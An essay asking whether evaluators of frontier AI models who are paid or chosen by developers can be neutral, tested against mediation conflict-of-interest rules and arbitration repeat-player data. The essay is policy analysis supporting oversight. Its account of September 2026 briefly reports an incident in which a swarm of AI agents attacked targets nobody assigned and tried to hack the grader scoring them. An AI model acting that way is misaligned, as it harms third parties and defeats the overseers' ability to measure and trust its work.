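# Can evaluators paid by AI developers be neutral? Conflicts of interest, disclosure and structural safeguards

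## Who evaluates frontier AI models, and who pays them

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies develop them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These developers test their own models and increasingly let outsiders test them too. An evaluator is any outside person or organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its practices. Developers mostly choose their own evaluators and decide what those evaluators may see, and in some cases they also pay them.

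Evaluation covers several jobs. In a capability test, the evaluator measures what a model can do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, has mostly worked on agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It measures abilities ranging from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail or cause harm, for instance by talking it past its safeguards. In an alignment assessment, the evaluator looks for signs that a model pursues goals its developer never intended. Apollo Research specialises in "scheming", where a model pursues such goals covertly. According to its *About Apollo*, the company tested OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025. An audit checks the company as much as the model. The auditor uses non-public information to compare a developer's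 claims and practices with a stated standard.

### Why outsiders do it at all

A developer knows its own model better than any outside evaluator can, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms develop frontier models, names three functions for outsiders in a report on third-party assessments. They can confirm the developer's findings (confirmation), test its safety claims with their own methods (robustness), or supply skills and labour that the developer lacks (supplementation).

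Confirmation sometimes means running a test again. If a developer reports that its model falls just short of the level at which its autonomous AI research would count as dangerous, an assessor can rerun the tests with the same prompts and scoring, and may find a coding error or a result that changes when someone rewords the prompt slightly. Other assessors review the method without running any tests. They check whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or just skill at puzzles, and whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or just knowledge of general microbiology. In the broadest kind of confirmation, the reviewer follows the developer's whole argument from the evidence to the conclusion that the model is safe, and looks for weak steps, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges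 that a reviewer of methods will miss errors that appear only when the test runs, and that a reviewer of documents sees the system as its designers intended it, which may differ from the system in operation.

How much it matters who pays an evaluator depends on what the evaluator is hired to do. When a developer hires a virologist to help design a test, it wants her knowledge, and few others need to care who pays her as long as the developer sincerely wants the answer. But when an evaluator is hired to confirm a result, people outside the company are expected to believe the result because a second party checked it, so they have to consider that party's motives when they judge the evidence.

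Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for examining AI systems, argues in its founders' letter that companies cannot be the main judges of their own systems' safety because that role conflicts with their commercial priorities. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds a practical reason for outside evaluation. The company holds safety information that it will not publish, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show this information to evaluators, who then publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

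In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside evaluator with deep access can therefore disagree publicly with the developer. But because readers cannot examine all of the evidence behind METR's judgment, they have to consider who METR is and what obligations it has, and to whom, when deciding how much weight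 to give that judgment.

### Impartial, independent, neutral

People often use these words as if they were interchangeable, and a lot of confusion follows.

Impartiality is a state of mind in which the examiner judges without bias. Independence is a fact about the arrangement, and means that the examiner has no ties that give the examined party power over them. A judge whom the government can dismiss at will is not independent, but she may still be impartial and decide every case on its merits, even when ruling against the government puts her career at risk. A judge appointed for life is independent, but if he holds a grudge against bankers, he is not impartial when he hears a banker's case.

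A neutral is a third party who serves all sides of a matter and favours none. Neutrality therefore depends on whom a person works for as well as how fairly she thinks. A landlord's lawyer may weigh a tenant's complaint fairly and advise her client to pay, but she isn't neutral, because she works for the landlord. A mediator who helps the landlord and tenant settle, and favours neither, is neutral.

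A conflict of interest is a relationship or stake that a reasonable person could see as affecting a judge's impartiality, whether or not it does. For example, a mediator in a landlord-tenant dispute has a conflict of interest if she owns shares in the landlord's company, even if she would have handled the dispute the same way without them.

The last clause of that definition is the important one, because anyone can check a published contract or list of shareholders but not an evaluator's state of mind. An evaluator who takes a developer's fee has a conflict of interest by definition but may still be scrupulously fair, so pointing out the conflict is not an accusation of dishonesty.

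An evaluator that refuses every fee can still lose its impartiality. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko asked Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, about embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer. Chiodo described auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to the staff drinks on Friday night, until the people they are supposed to criticise are almost their friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the setup "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." But Chiodo also argued that auditors need access to people above all, because even a million documents are useless to them on their own. If he is right on both counts, auditors need close contact with a developer's staff to do their work, but that contact makes their audits harder to trust.

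### Where the money comes from

The simplest arrangement is for a developer to hire a commercial firm under contract. Anthropic, for example, pays the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work.

Apollo is harder to classify. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. It cited growing market demand for its research and evaluations, which it thought a non-profit would struggle to meet at scale. Venture investors supplied its first round of capital, and philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research. A separate team builds tools for monitoring AI agents and is first pursuing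 customers at the frontier of developing or using such agents. Some of the companies that Apollo evaluates are therefore natural buyers of its product, and this tie would exist even if Apollo evaluated them for free. Apollo has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders, and who may put its mission ahead of other considerations.

The non-profits disagree about whether to charge developers. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. It does use substantial free tokens from developers, which are the units in which they meter and sell the use of their models. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI raises the concern that a charity working for a rich company free of charge is using its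 donors' money to subsidise that company. FAR.AI therefore charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, and caps this income at 10% of its annual revenue. The cap reduces the pressure to please developers, because FAR.AI would lose at most a tenth of its income if they stopped hiring it, but it doesn't remove that pressure.

Epoch AI, which studies the progress of AI, gets most of its funding from grants and donations, according to its *Support us*, but it also has contracts with large AI companies. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists engagements that include model evaluations for Google DeepMind in 2025 and, in 2026, an evaluation of DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" on Epoch's own mathematics benchmark. Transluce, a non-profit, has appealed for donations, and developers have used its tools in aligning their models.

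Governments also run evaluators. Britain has its AI Security Institute, which helps fund METR. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already evaluates some of the large companies' models. The Biden administration created the center in 2023, and its supporters expected labs to submit models voluntarily, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). With public funding, developers don't pay the evaluator, but they still decide whether to give it access.

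| Kind of evaluator | Organisation | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial firm | Accenture, through Faculty | The developer, under contract |
| Commercial firm | Apollo Research | Venture investors and some philanthropy; it also has a monitoring product |
| Non-profit that refuses developers' fees | METR | Donors and a small EU contract; developers give free tokens |
| Non-profit that accepts them | FAR.AI | Philanthropy, with developers' fees up to 10% of revenue |
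| Non-profit that accepts them | Epoch AI | Mostly grants and donations, with some company contracts |
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Taxpayers |

### September 2026

These arrangements mattered mainly to specialists until September 12, 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI. His second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the "grader" scoring their work.

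A promise to slow down means little if nobody can check it, so Amodei's plan began with outside verification. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The team would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models during and after training. Apollo Research made a similar argument later that month, saying that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately, without waiting for its competitors. He cited banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because those supervisors act for a regulator, and a developer that picks its own evaluators has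 no equivalent oversight.

Amodei also promised evaluators the right to publish their findings, free from the company's editorial control. According to Krywko, Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thought that a company which reserves any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expected political and commercial considerations to determine what was redacted. METR's report, which appeared less than two months later, bears out part of their worry. It included the evaluators' conclusions, but was so heavily redacted that the public saw rather little of the evidence.

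Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX soon responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). OpenAI's representatives told reporters that the labs needed independent auditors if the government would not regulate. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their work with outside evaluators. On September 29 the heads of the leading companies met President Trump at the White House. Six firms signed a voluntary accord there on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

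Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and setting the terms of their own safety protocols, as ABC News reported. These criticisms don't show that the pledges were insincere. Amodei has since gone beyond voluntary action in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing legislation that would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Until such a law exists, the companies set the rules for their own evaluations.

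Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. A month later, when Anthropic announced that METR's team had started to receive employee-like access, it listed independence among the things an evaluator needs, meaning that the evaluator should hold no equity in the company it examines and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It is hard to see how a firm paid by the developer meets that condition in full, and Anthropic named Accenture as one of its evaluators in the same announcement.

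Under a long-standing rule, mediators must either have no conflict of interest or disclose it fully and serve only if all the parties agree. An AI evaluator also stands between parties, the developer and everyone affected by its models, most of whom never meet the evaluator or see its contract. Can an evaluator be neutral when the developer chose it, gave it access and often pays it? If disclosing those ties is not enough, what would be?

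## What mediation requires of a neutral party

The US Administrative Dispute Resolution Act sets out the mediators' rule on conflicts of interest for disputes that federal agencies settle without going to court, such as a builder's claim that an agency underpaid it. Congress passed the relevant section in 1990 and amended it in 1996, according to Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010). The Act defines a neutral as someone who "functions specifically to aid the parties in resolving the controversy", as quoted on the federal government's page *Neutral Defined*. Under section 573, in the official text on GovInfo, a neutral "shall have no official, financial, or personal conflict of interest" in the matter unless she discloses the interest fully, in writing, to all the parties and they all agree that she may serve.

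Suppose that the mediator in the builder's case owns shares in the building company. She must disclose this in writing. According to the Federal Interagency Alternative Dispute Resolution (ADR) Working Group's *A Guide for Federal Employee Mediators* (2006), she must make sure that all the parties know the precise nature of her relationship with any of them, so a vague note about links to the industry is not enough. Her disclosure must reach the agency as well as the builder. The builder may already know who its shareholders are, and the agency is the party that stands to lose from the tie. She can continue only if both then agree to keep her.

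If any one of these requirements is missing, the others lose most of their value. Full disclosure to the wrong people protects nobody, and a party who learns about the shares but can't refuse the mediator gains only information. The parties can also change their minds later, because under the Act a mediator serves at their will. An official comment on a mediation bill before the Maine Legislature similarly explains that mediators disclose conflicts to let the parties decide for themselves and to protect the integrity of the process. It also warns lawyers against using the duty to search speculatively through a mediator's past.

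The parties cannot waive some conflicts. The Working Group warns that other statutes or regulations may bar a mediator no matter what she discloses. For example, a directive of the federal equal employment agency bars an official who has investigated a discrimination complaint from later mediating it.

### The Model Standards, from impartiality to withdrawal

According to the federal summary *Ethics for Neutrals*, any ethical rules for mediators outside the federal government come from the states. Three professional bodies wrote a common set of standards in 1994, and their successors revised it as the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution's *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005). These standards have no legal force until a court or regulator adopts them, but Weidner (2006), in *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators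 (2005)*, reports that many states had adopted the 1994 version or based their own codes on it. A mediator must follow any provision of the 2005 text that uses "shall" and may depart from one that uses "should" only for very strong reasons.

The first standard protects the parties' freedom to make their own choices, and the second requires the mediator to be impartial. A mediator who can't be impartial must decline the case, and one who stops being impartial during the case must withdraw. There is no provision for the parties to waive this requirement. She must also avoid conduct that looks partial, so she should decline gifts or loans that would raise doubts about her impartiality, although she may accept a small courtesy where custom calls for it.

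Next, the mediator has to look for conflicts of interest. Meyerson, who started the revision when he chaired the American Bar Association's dispute resolution section, notes in *ABA, AAA, and ACR Adopt Revised Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* that the 1994 version imposed no such duty. Since 2005, a mediator has had to make a reasonable inquiry into any facts that a reasonable person would think likely to create a conflict. How much she has to do depends on where she works. Weidner, drawing on the notes of the committee's reporter, explains that a mediator in a law firm should probably check all the firm's clients, while one at a small community agency may only need to ask the parties.

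A mediator must disclose, as soon as practicable, anything she finds that could reasonably raise a question about her impartiality. This covers actual and potential conflicts, and past and present relationships. If she learns something new during the case, she must disclose that too. According to Weidner, the drafters accepted that a mediator who gets a significant portion of her work from a single source may need to disclose this. They declined to list examples because they feared that people would treat any relationship missing from the list as permitted.

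Their caution left the standard vague. The State Bar of Michigan (2026) has a proposal to specify which relationships mediators should disclose, prompted by an appeal court decision and a disciplinary ruling that both criticized how unclear a mediator's "conflict of interest" was.

After disclosure, the mediator may proceed if all the parties agree to waive the conflict. But the standards don't allow parties to waive every conflict. If a conflict "might reasonably be viewed as undermining the integrity of the mediation", the mediator must withdraw or decline, even if every party wants her to stay. The 1994 version, by the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Society of Professionals in Dispute Resolution, had a similar limit, but it applied only where the conflict "casts serious doubt on the integrity of the process". The newer test is easier to meet, depends on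 how a reasonable observer might see the conflict, and explicitly applies regardless of the parties' wishes.

Some conflicts are too serious for the parties to waive, even when both know the facts and are content to proceed. Weidner explains that the integrity of the process may sometimes matter more than the parties' freedom to choose. The standards also list public confidence in mediation among their three goals, which supports this limit. A party can waive a protection that exists for his own benefit, but not on behalf of strangers who rely on the process being honest. Enforcement is weak, however, because the mediator herself decides whether her conflict is too serious to waive, when withdrawing would mean losing the job, and the standards carry no penalty if she decides wrongly.

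A mediator's duties continue after the case closes. Under the 1994 version, she needed the consent of all parties before doing professional work for one of them in a related matter, or in an unrelated matter if the work would raise legitimate questions about the mediation. The 2005 version drops the consent provision. A mediator must not form any later relationship with a participant that would raise questions about the integrity of the mediation, and she should consider how much time has passed, the nature of the relationship and the services she would provide. An earlier draft would have stopped mediators from soliciting any future professional work from the parties, but Meyerson reports that public commenters found this too severe. The committee thought that a party who liked a mediator's skills should be free to hire her again.

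Some mediators want to drop the rule altogether. In *Thoughts on 2005 Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators*, a submission to a committee on the standards, Best (2026) proposes limiting the duty to the mediation itself. Best argues that the present rule is unenforceable because nobody can measure or control what other people might perceive. Best also argues that the rule deprives organisations of coaching and training from people who already know them. The enforcement point is fair, but a mediator may hope during the mediation that one party will hire her afterwards, so a rule about later work also protects the mediation itself.

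### Who may pay the mediator

Under the standards, a mediator must give every party true and complete information about her fees and must not charge in a way that impairs her impartiality. The standards don't require the parties to split the fees.

The standard rules out contingent fees, which depend on the result of the mediation or the size of the settlement. A mediator who receives 5% of the settlement has a reason to push the sum up, which favors the claimant, and earns nothing if the parties don't settle. The ban is only a "should not", although the broader duty above it is a "shall". Meyerson recounts that a draft of the revision left the ban out, after the committee had heard anecdotally that such fees were not uncommon. Members of several sections of the American Bar Association felt very strongly that a mediator should have no financial interest in the outcome, and the drafters put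 the ban back.

A mediator may accept unequal payment from the parties, which the 1994 version did not address, so long as she doesn't let it affect her impartiality. Meyerson notes that such payment is common in employment disputes. Weidner describes two risks that worried the drafters. A party who discovers the arrangement afterwards may suspect that the outcome favoured whoever paid more, and the bigger payer may be the mediator's main or only client. The drafters allowed unequal payment anyway, because many parties are comfortable with it and some could not otherwise afford mediation. Weidner understands the permission to depend on the mediator disclosing who pays what.

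Payment by one side therefore doesn't by itself disqualify a mediator. The drafters worried more about payment that the other side doesn't know about and about a mediator who can't afford to lose the client.

Even a fee that doesn't depend on the outcome can distort a mediator's work. Best objects to day rates, which reward a mediator for stretching a three-hour conversation to eight hours, and says it is an open secret that some mediators let a case run into the evening, when tired parties will sign. A day rate gives the mediator no reason to prefer either side, but it does give her a reason to wear them both down, and the party with less stamina or less help may come out worse.

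### Mediators advise and arbitrators decide

The rule can be lenient partly because a mediator decides nothing. A biased mediator could still do real damage, because in what Best describes as today's dominant practice, the parties sit in separate rooms while the mediator carries messages between them and filters what each one hears. But each party can refuse the terms and leave.

An arbitrator hears both sides and then issues a decision, so the loser can't protect himself from a biased arbitrator by declining to sign. The federal Act nevertheless applies the same conflict-of-interest test to arbitrators and mediators. PolicyRisk's *§577 Arbitrators* gives the text, which requires an arbitrator to meet the criteria of section 573 and entitles the parties to take part in choosing her. Arbitration also has a protection that would make most mediation impossible. *Ethics for Neutrals* explains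 that one party may not communicate privately with an arbitrator unless the parties agree otherwise. The Model Standards forbid a mediator to take on a second role in the same dispute, such as arbitrator, until she has explained what would change and the parties have consented.

An AI evaluator who publishes a verdict on a model is closer to an arbitrator than to a mediator in this respect. Arbitration is also the better place to look for evidence, because researchers can count the wins, losses and sums of money in arbitrators' awards.

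### When one side brings regular business

Many American employers require their staff, as a condition of the job, to take disputes to arbitration instead of court. Researchers call a large employer a repeat player because it may go to arbitration many times, while an employee will rarely go more than once. The arbitrator may have no shares in the company, have no friends there and pass any ordinary check for conflicts, but only the employer is likely to need an arbitrator again.

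In *Employment Arbitration*, published under the name Lisa Bingham, Amsler (1997) examined 270 commercial and employment awards from 1993 and 1994. She counted an employer as a repeat player if it appeared more than once in the sample. Repeat players won significantly more often. Employees who beat them recovered 11% of what they had claimed, compared with 48% against employers that appeared once. Critics replied that the result showed only that regular participants do better, not that arbitrators were courting future business.

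California requires arbitration providers to publish basic facts about their cases, which made a larger dataset available. Colvin (2011), in *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration*, used the American Arbitration Association's filings, which included its cases nationwide. They covered 3,945 employment arbitrations filed and closed between 2003 and 2007, all under procedures that employers had written. Most settled or were withdrawn, and 1,213 reached an award. Employees won 21.4% of those, counting any award of damages, however small, as a win.

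| Employer and arbitrator | Awards | Employee win rate | Mean award, counting losses as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer with one case in the data | 367 | 31.6% | $40,546 |
| Employer with several cases | 845 | 16.9% | $16,134 |
| Several cases, no repeat pairing with this arbitrator | 628 | 18.6% | $19,146 |
| Several cases, more than one before this arbitrator | 216 | 12.0% | $7,451 |

The arbitrator's fee can't explain these gaps. The association's rules require the employer to pay it so that employees aren't deterred by the cost of bringing a claim, and employers paid the whole fee in 97% of cases. One-time and repeat employers therefore paid alike, yet employees did nearly twice as well against one-time employers. Payment by one side might still tilt every case a little, but there were hardly any cases with shared fees to compare. The figures do allow a test of whether the prospect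 of more work makes a difference.

Colvin set out six possible explanations for the advantage of repeat employers. Large employers can afford better lawyers, and they learn how arbitration works. They may also treat staff more fairly, or settle strong complaints through internal procedures so that mostly weak ones reach a hearing. These four would give repeat employers an advantage before any arbitrator, and two of them involve no unfairness. The other two concern the employer's relationship with a particular arbitrator. The arbitrator may favour the employer in the hope of being chosen again. Or the employer may learn over time which arbitrators tend to favour it and keep picking them, while the employee, who is new to arbitration, doesn't know whom to reject.

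To separate the two groups, Colvin looked only at repeat employers and found that they did better still when the same arbitrator heard more than one of their cases, as the last two rows of the table show. The difference in win rates was statistically significant, but the difference in mean awards was not. After he adjusted for the year and for whether the employee had a lawyer, the odds of an employee winning were about 49% lower against a repeat employer, and a further 40% lower in a repeat pairing. Employees without a lawyer in repeat pairings did worst, winning 8.0% of the time.

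Some researchers argue that the first case of a pair shouldn't count as a repeat pairing, because an arbitrator can only return a favour from the second case onwards. Colvin, however, thought that an arbitrator who wanted more work could signal it in her first decision. Under the critics' method the gap was much the same, 11.4% against 17.9%, but the evidence for it was weaker, with statistical significance only at the 10% level.

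Employees won about 26 of the 216 repeat pairings, but would have won about 40 at the rate for other repeat employers. That shortfall is noticeable, but it amounts to some 14 cases. The filings also left out the legal basis of each claim, so Colvin couldn't check whether weaker cases happened to fall into the repeat pairings. His adjustment treated an employer with two cases the same as one with fifty. The one with fifty is more likely to meet the same arbitrator twice and to have excellent lawyers, so some of the apparent pairing effect may really be an effect of size. Colvin suspected an error in the other direction, because experienced lawyers for employees may agree with employers to reuse an arbitrator both sides trust, and those fair pairings would hide part of the harm done in the others.

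Later studies agree that large repeat employers have an advantage, but agree less clearly on whether employers also benefit from repeat pairings with the same arbitrator. *Individual Employment Rights Arbitration in the United States* covered 2,802 awards from eleven years of the association's cases and found both effects. A study of 5,883 cases that employees brought between July 2009 and December 2013, whose abstract appears in Disputing's *Employment Arbitration After the Revolution*, found that employees were less likely to win against the heaviest repeat players. It contrasted this with its result for repeat pairings, which suggests that in those years an employer's scale mattered more than its history with a particular arbitrator. *Arbitration Nation* proposes a bounty for lawyers who win in arbitration, to attract skilled lawyers to the employees' side and offset the companies' advantage.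 That remedy makes most sense if the advantage comes largely from expertise.

On this evidence, repeat business probably helps employers mainly through skill and resources, and there is some, less certain, evidence that their relationships with arbitrators help too. The data don't show whether arbitrators are biased or employers choose them well, but the difference matters little to the employee. If employers learn whom to pick, results will still favour them even if every arbitrator is sincere and has no conflict to disclose except past work for the employer.

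Colvin contrasts this with labour arbitration in unionised workplaces, where the union returns to arbitration as often as management does. Both sides know the arbitrators' records, and an arbitrator who wants steady work has to remain acceptable to both.

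## The mediation rule applied to an evaluator paid by the developer

A union that distrusts an arbitrator can refuse to have her again. When an AI developer hires an evaluator, nobody has that power on behalf of the people who will live with the developer's models. An argument about paid evaluators starts from this gap:

1. A neutral with a conflict of interest may serve only if she discloses it fully and all the affected parties agree.
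2. Payment by the developer is a conflict of interest.
3. The public is an affected party.
4. The public has not agreed.
5. So disclosure alone does not make a paid evaluator neutral in the mediator's sense.

If the argument works, it shows only that an evaluator paid by the developer doesn't become neutral by disclosing who pays her. She may still be honest, skilled and right about a model.

### Who has to agree

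The first premise goes further than mediation law. The federal Act requires agreement only from the parties to the dispute, a much smaller group than everyone the outcome affects. When a builder and an agency settle, taxpayers pay, but a mediator who owns shares in the building company doesn't need their consent, and no mediation would ever start if she did.

The mediator can leave the taxpayers out because the agency looks after their money and can refuse her. But most people who rely on an evaluator's report have no such representative. The developer hires the evaluator partly so that customers, officials and everyone else exposed to the model will believe what the developer tells them about safety. If the evaluator is too lenient, they bear much of the harm. A faithful version of the rule would therefore require agreement from the people the developer wants to rely on the evaluator, or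 from someone entitled to act for them.

The mediation Act doesn't bind AI evaluators, so its rule applies to them only by analogy. Someone could accept the rule for mediators and still hold that consent matters only among people who have entered a process together. On that view, the evaluator is a consultant to the developer and owes outsiders nothing. Her report then gives outsiders little more reason to believe the company than any other document it paid for.

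### Whether a fee creates a conflict

An obvious argument against the second premise is that mediators themselves may accept unequal payment from the parties, and employers routinely pay an arbitrator's whole fee even when an employee's livelihood depends on the case. If one-sided payment is compatible with neutrality there, a developer's fee should be too.

Some of the people pressing for tougher evaluation seem to accept this. More than 100 people, including the well-known AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The signatories want embedded evaluators that no frontier developer owns or governs, that do no other significant business with the developer, and that take no payment that depends on their findings, but they didn't ask for a ban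 on fees.

Mediation allows unequal payment in a setting where the other party can refuse the mediator at the start and reject the settlement at the end, and where the mediator should disclose who pays what. One-sided payment is therefore still subject to the rule about disclosure and agreement. Without those protections, an evaluator paid by the developer is like a mediator hired by the landlord alone who tells the tenant that the building is safe.

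The prospect of future fees also matters more than the current fee. In Colvin's arbitration data, employers nearly always paid, but employees did worse against employers who were likely to need an arbitrator again. There are only a few frontier developers, so an evaluator who loses one as a client loses a sizeable part of her market. The Forum's signatories evidently see this danger, because they also call for funding that evaluators can rely on even after reaching unflattering conclusions.

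The conflict's severity depends on the contract. It is weak if the developer pays a single flat fee in advance to a firm that wants no more work from it, and strong if a renewable contract supplies half of an evaluator's income. Both cases count as conflicts under the usual definition, since a reasonable person could see either arrangement as affecting the evaluator's judgment. The second premise holds for the contracts that evaluators are likely to sign.

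### Whether there are two sides

Another response is to deny that an evaluator is a mediator at all. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims, drawing on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. If a developer claims to monitor every use of a model by its own staff, that claim is true or false no matter who pays the person checking it. On this view, the evaluator is like a laboratory that tests drinking water. Nobody asks the townspeople to approve the laboratory's contracts, and they need it only to use a sound method and report correct readings.

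If an evaluator publishes her test and everyone who reruns it gets the same score, it hardly matters who paid her. But much of her work depends on judgment. She chooses which claims to check, how hard to push the model towards misbehaving and when to stop. If she finds nothing dangerous in a week, she has to decide whether the model is safe or the week was too short. Readers who can't see the redacted evidence have to trust her decision.

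Arbitrators find facts too. An arbitrator may have to decide whether a builder laid concrete to the agreed depth. That question has a true answer, but any shares she holds in the building company are still relevant.

An evaluation also has two sides in the ordinary sense, because a developer gains by releasing a model sooner, while other people carry much of the risk if its safety claims are false. Developers say the evaluations are partly for those people. Anthropic said it works with outside evaluators because it wants to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions, and it expects embedded evaluators to give the public a more informed account of benefits and risks. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that evaluators can't simply declare themselves independent, because independence depends on whether a reasonable outsider would see them as free from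 undue influence.

Members of the public disagree about AI. A patient waiting for a new drug may want models released faster, while a translator who is losing work to them may want them released more slowly or not at all. Both still need the safety report to be accurate, and the third premise requires them to agree only on that.

### Whether readers can make their own allowance

A party to a mediation needs the right to refuse a mediator because a bad one can do harm during the mediation. A reader of a safety report can disbelieve it, as buyers do with a seller's survey and shoppers do with a review that a manufacturer sponsored. If the evaluator discloses her fee, each reader can decide how far to trust her, so nobody's consent seems necessary. Disclosure also gives other experts a reason to examine her work more closely.

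Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 models are dangerous and evaluators always pass the 80 safe ones. An evaluator with no stake in the result catches 18 of the dangerous models and passes 2. A conflicted evaluator doesn't look as hard, so she catches 12 and passes 8.

| Evaluator | Safe models passed | Dangerous models passed | Chance that a passed model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
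| No stake | 80 | 2 | 2 in 82, about 2% |
| Conflicted | 80 | 8 | 8 in 88, about 9% |

A reader who knew these figures could correct for the conflict exactly, by treating a pass from the conflicted evaluator as leaving a 9% risk that the model is dangerous. In practice he knows only that a conflict exists. The evaluator might be passing 3 dangerous models or 15, which would put the risk at about 4% or 16%, and he can't tell which from her disclosure.

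A reader who discounts the report perfectly has the right belief about the risk, but six more dangerous models have passed, and he is still exposed to them. A party can stop a mediation by refusing the mediator, whereas the developer can release the model even if the reader refuses to believe the report. His freedom to disbelieve is worth having, but it is a much weaker protection than the mediators' rule.

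### Whether someone can agree for the public

The public can agree to things through institutions, so the fourth premise does not follow from the fact that nobody has asked the public about any evaluator's contract. The agency in the builder's case accepts or refuses a mediator on behalf of millions of taxpayers, and legislatures let companies pay for audits that investors rely on. If a legislature decided that developers may pay evaluators on certain terms, that would count as agreement even though many citizens would dislike it. Requiring everyone's consent would mean that no evaluator could ever be neutral, so the requirement could not be used to distinguish good arrangements from bad ones.

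This objection succeeds against any demand for individual consent. The fourth premise would also be false if the institution learned the precise ties, had the power to refuse and could change its mind later, as a party to a mediation can. A law could arrange this case by case, or it could list the acceptable ties in advance and let a regulator apply the list.

The White House accord of September 2026 falls well short of that. As Anthropic describes it, the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge doesn't amount to approval of any particular evaluator, and the developers still choose them. For example, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that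 safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests that companies produce themselves or on vendors they select.

Developers also cannot treat the public's silence as agreement. People who use a chatbot have accepted its terms of service but not its evaluator, and people who have never used one have accepted neither. The fourth premise therefore holds for now, and so the conclusion does too. A government could change this premise more easily than the other three.

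### Anthropic and Accenture

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture. A team led by Accenture's Faculty unit will red-team Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test safeguards from inside the company.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build the capacity for embedded evaluation. The money is not a fee. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic and Accenture to partner in frontier AI models evaluation* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, described these sums as commitments, but Anthropic wrote only that the companies "expect" to invest them. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly. In the same announcement, as Stanciuc reported, it said that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet.

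The two companies were already close. Anthropic (2025) had announced the previous December that they were forming a joint business group, making Anthropic one of Accenture's select strategic partners. About 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude, Anthropic's model. Tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what Amodei called Anthropic's largest deployment ever. Together, the companies also planned to create a product to help businesses adopt Claude Code, develop offerings for banks, hospitals and public bodies, and invest in a centre inside Accenture that would design more such offerings. Accenture now markets a cybersecurity platform that it launched with Anthropic, and offers clients "a ready-made bench of Claude experts".

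A mediator with ties like these would first have to disclose them. Anthropic does well on this step, because it said plainly that it pays Faculty and both companies had publicised their partnership long before. A mediator would also have to explain the precise nature of the relationship. Here, that would include how much each company earns from the joint business and what would happen to that income if Faculty reported something alarming.

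Next, the parties would have to agree. Anthropic, the company being examined, and Accenture, its examiner, did agree, but the public had no representative who could have rejected Accenture.

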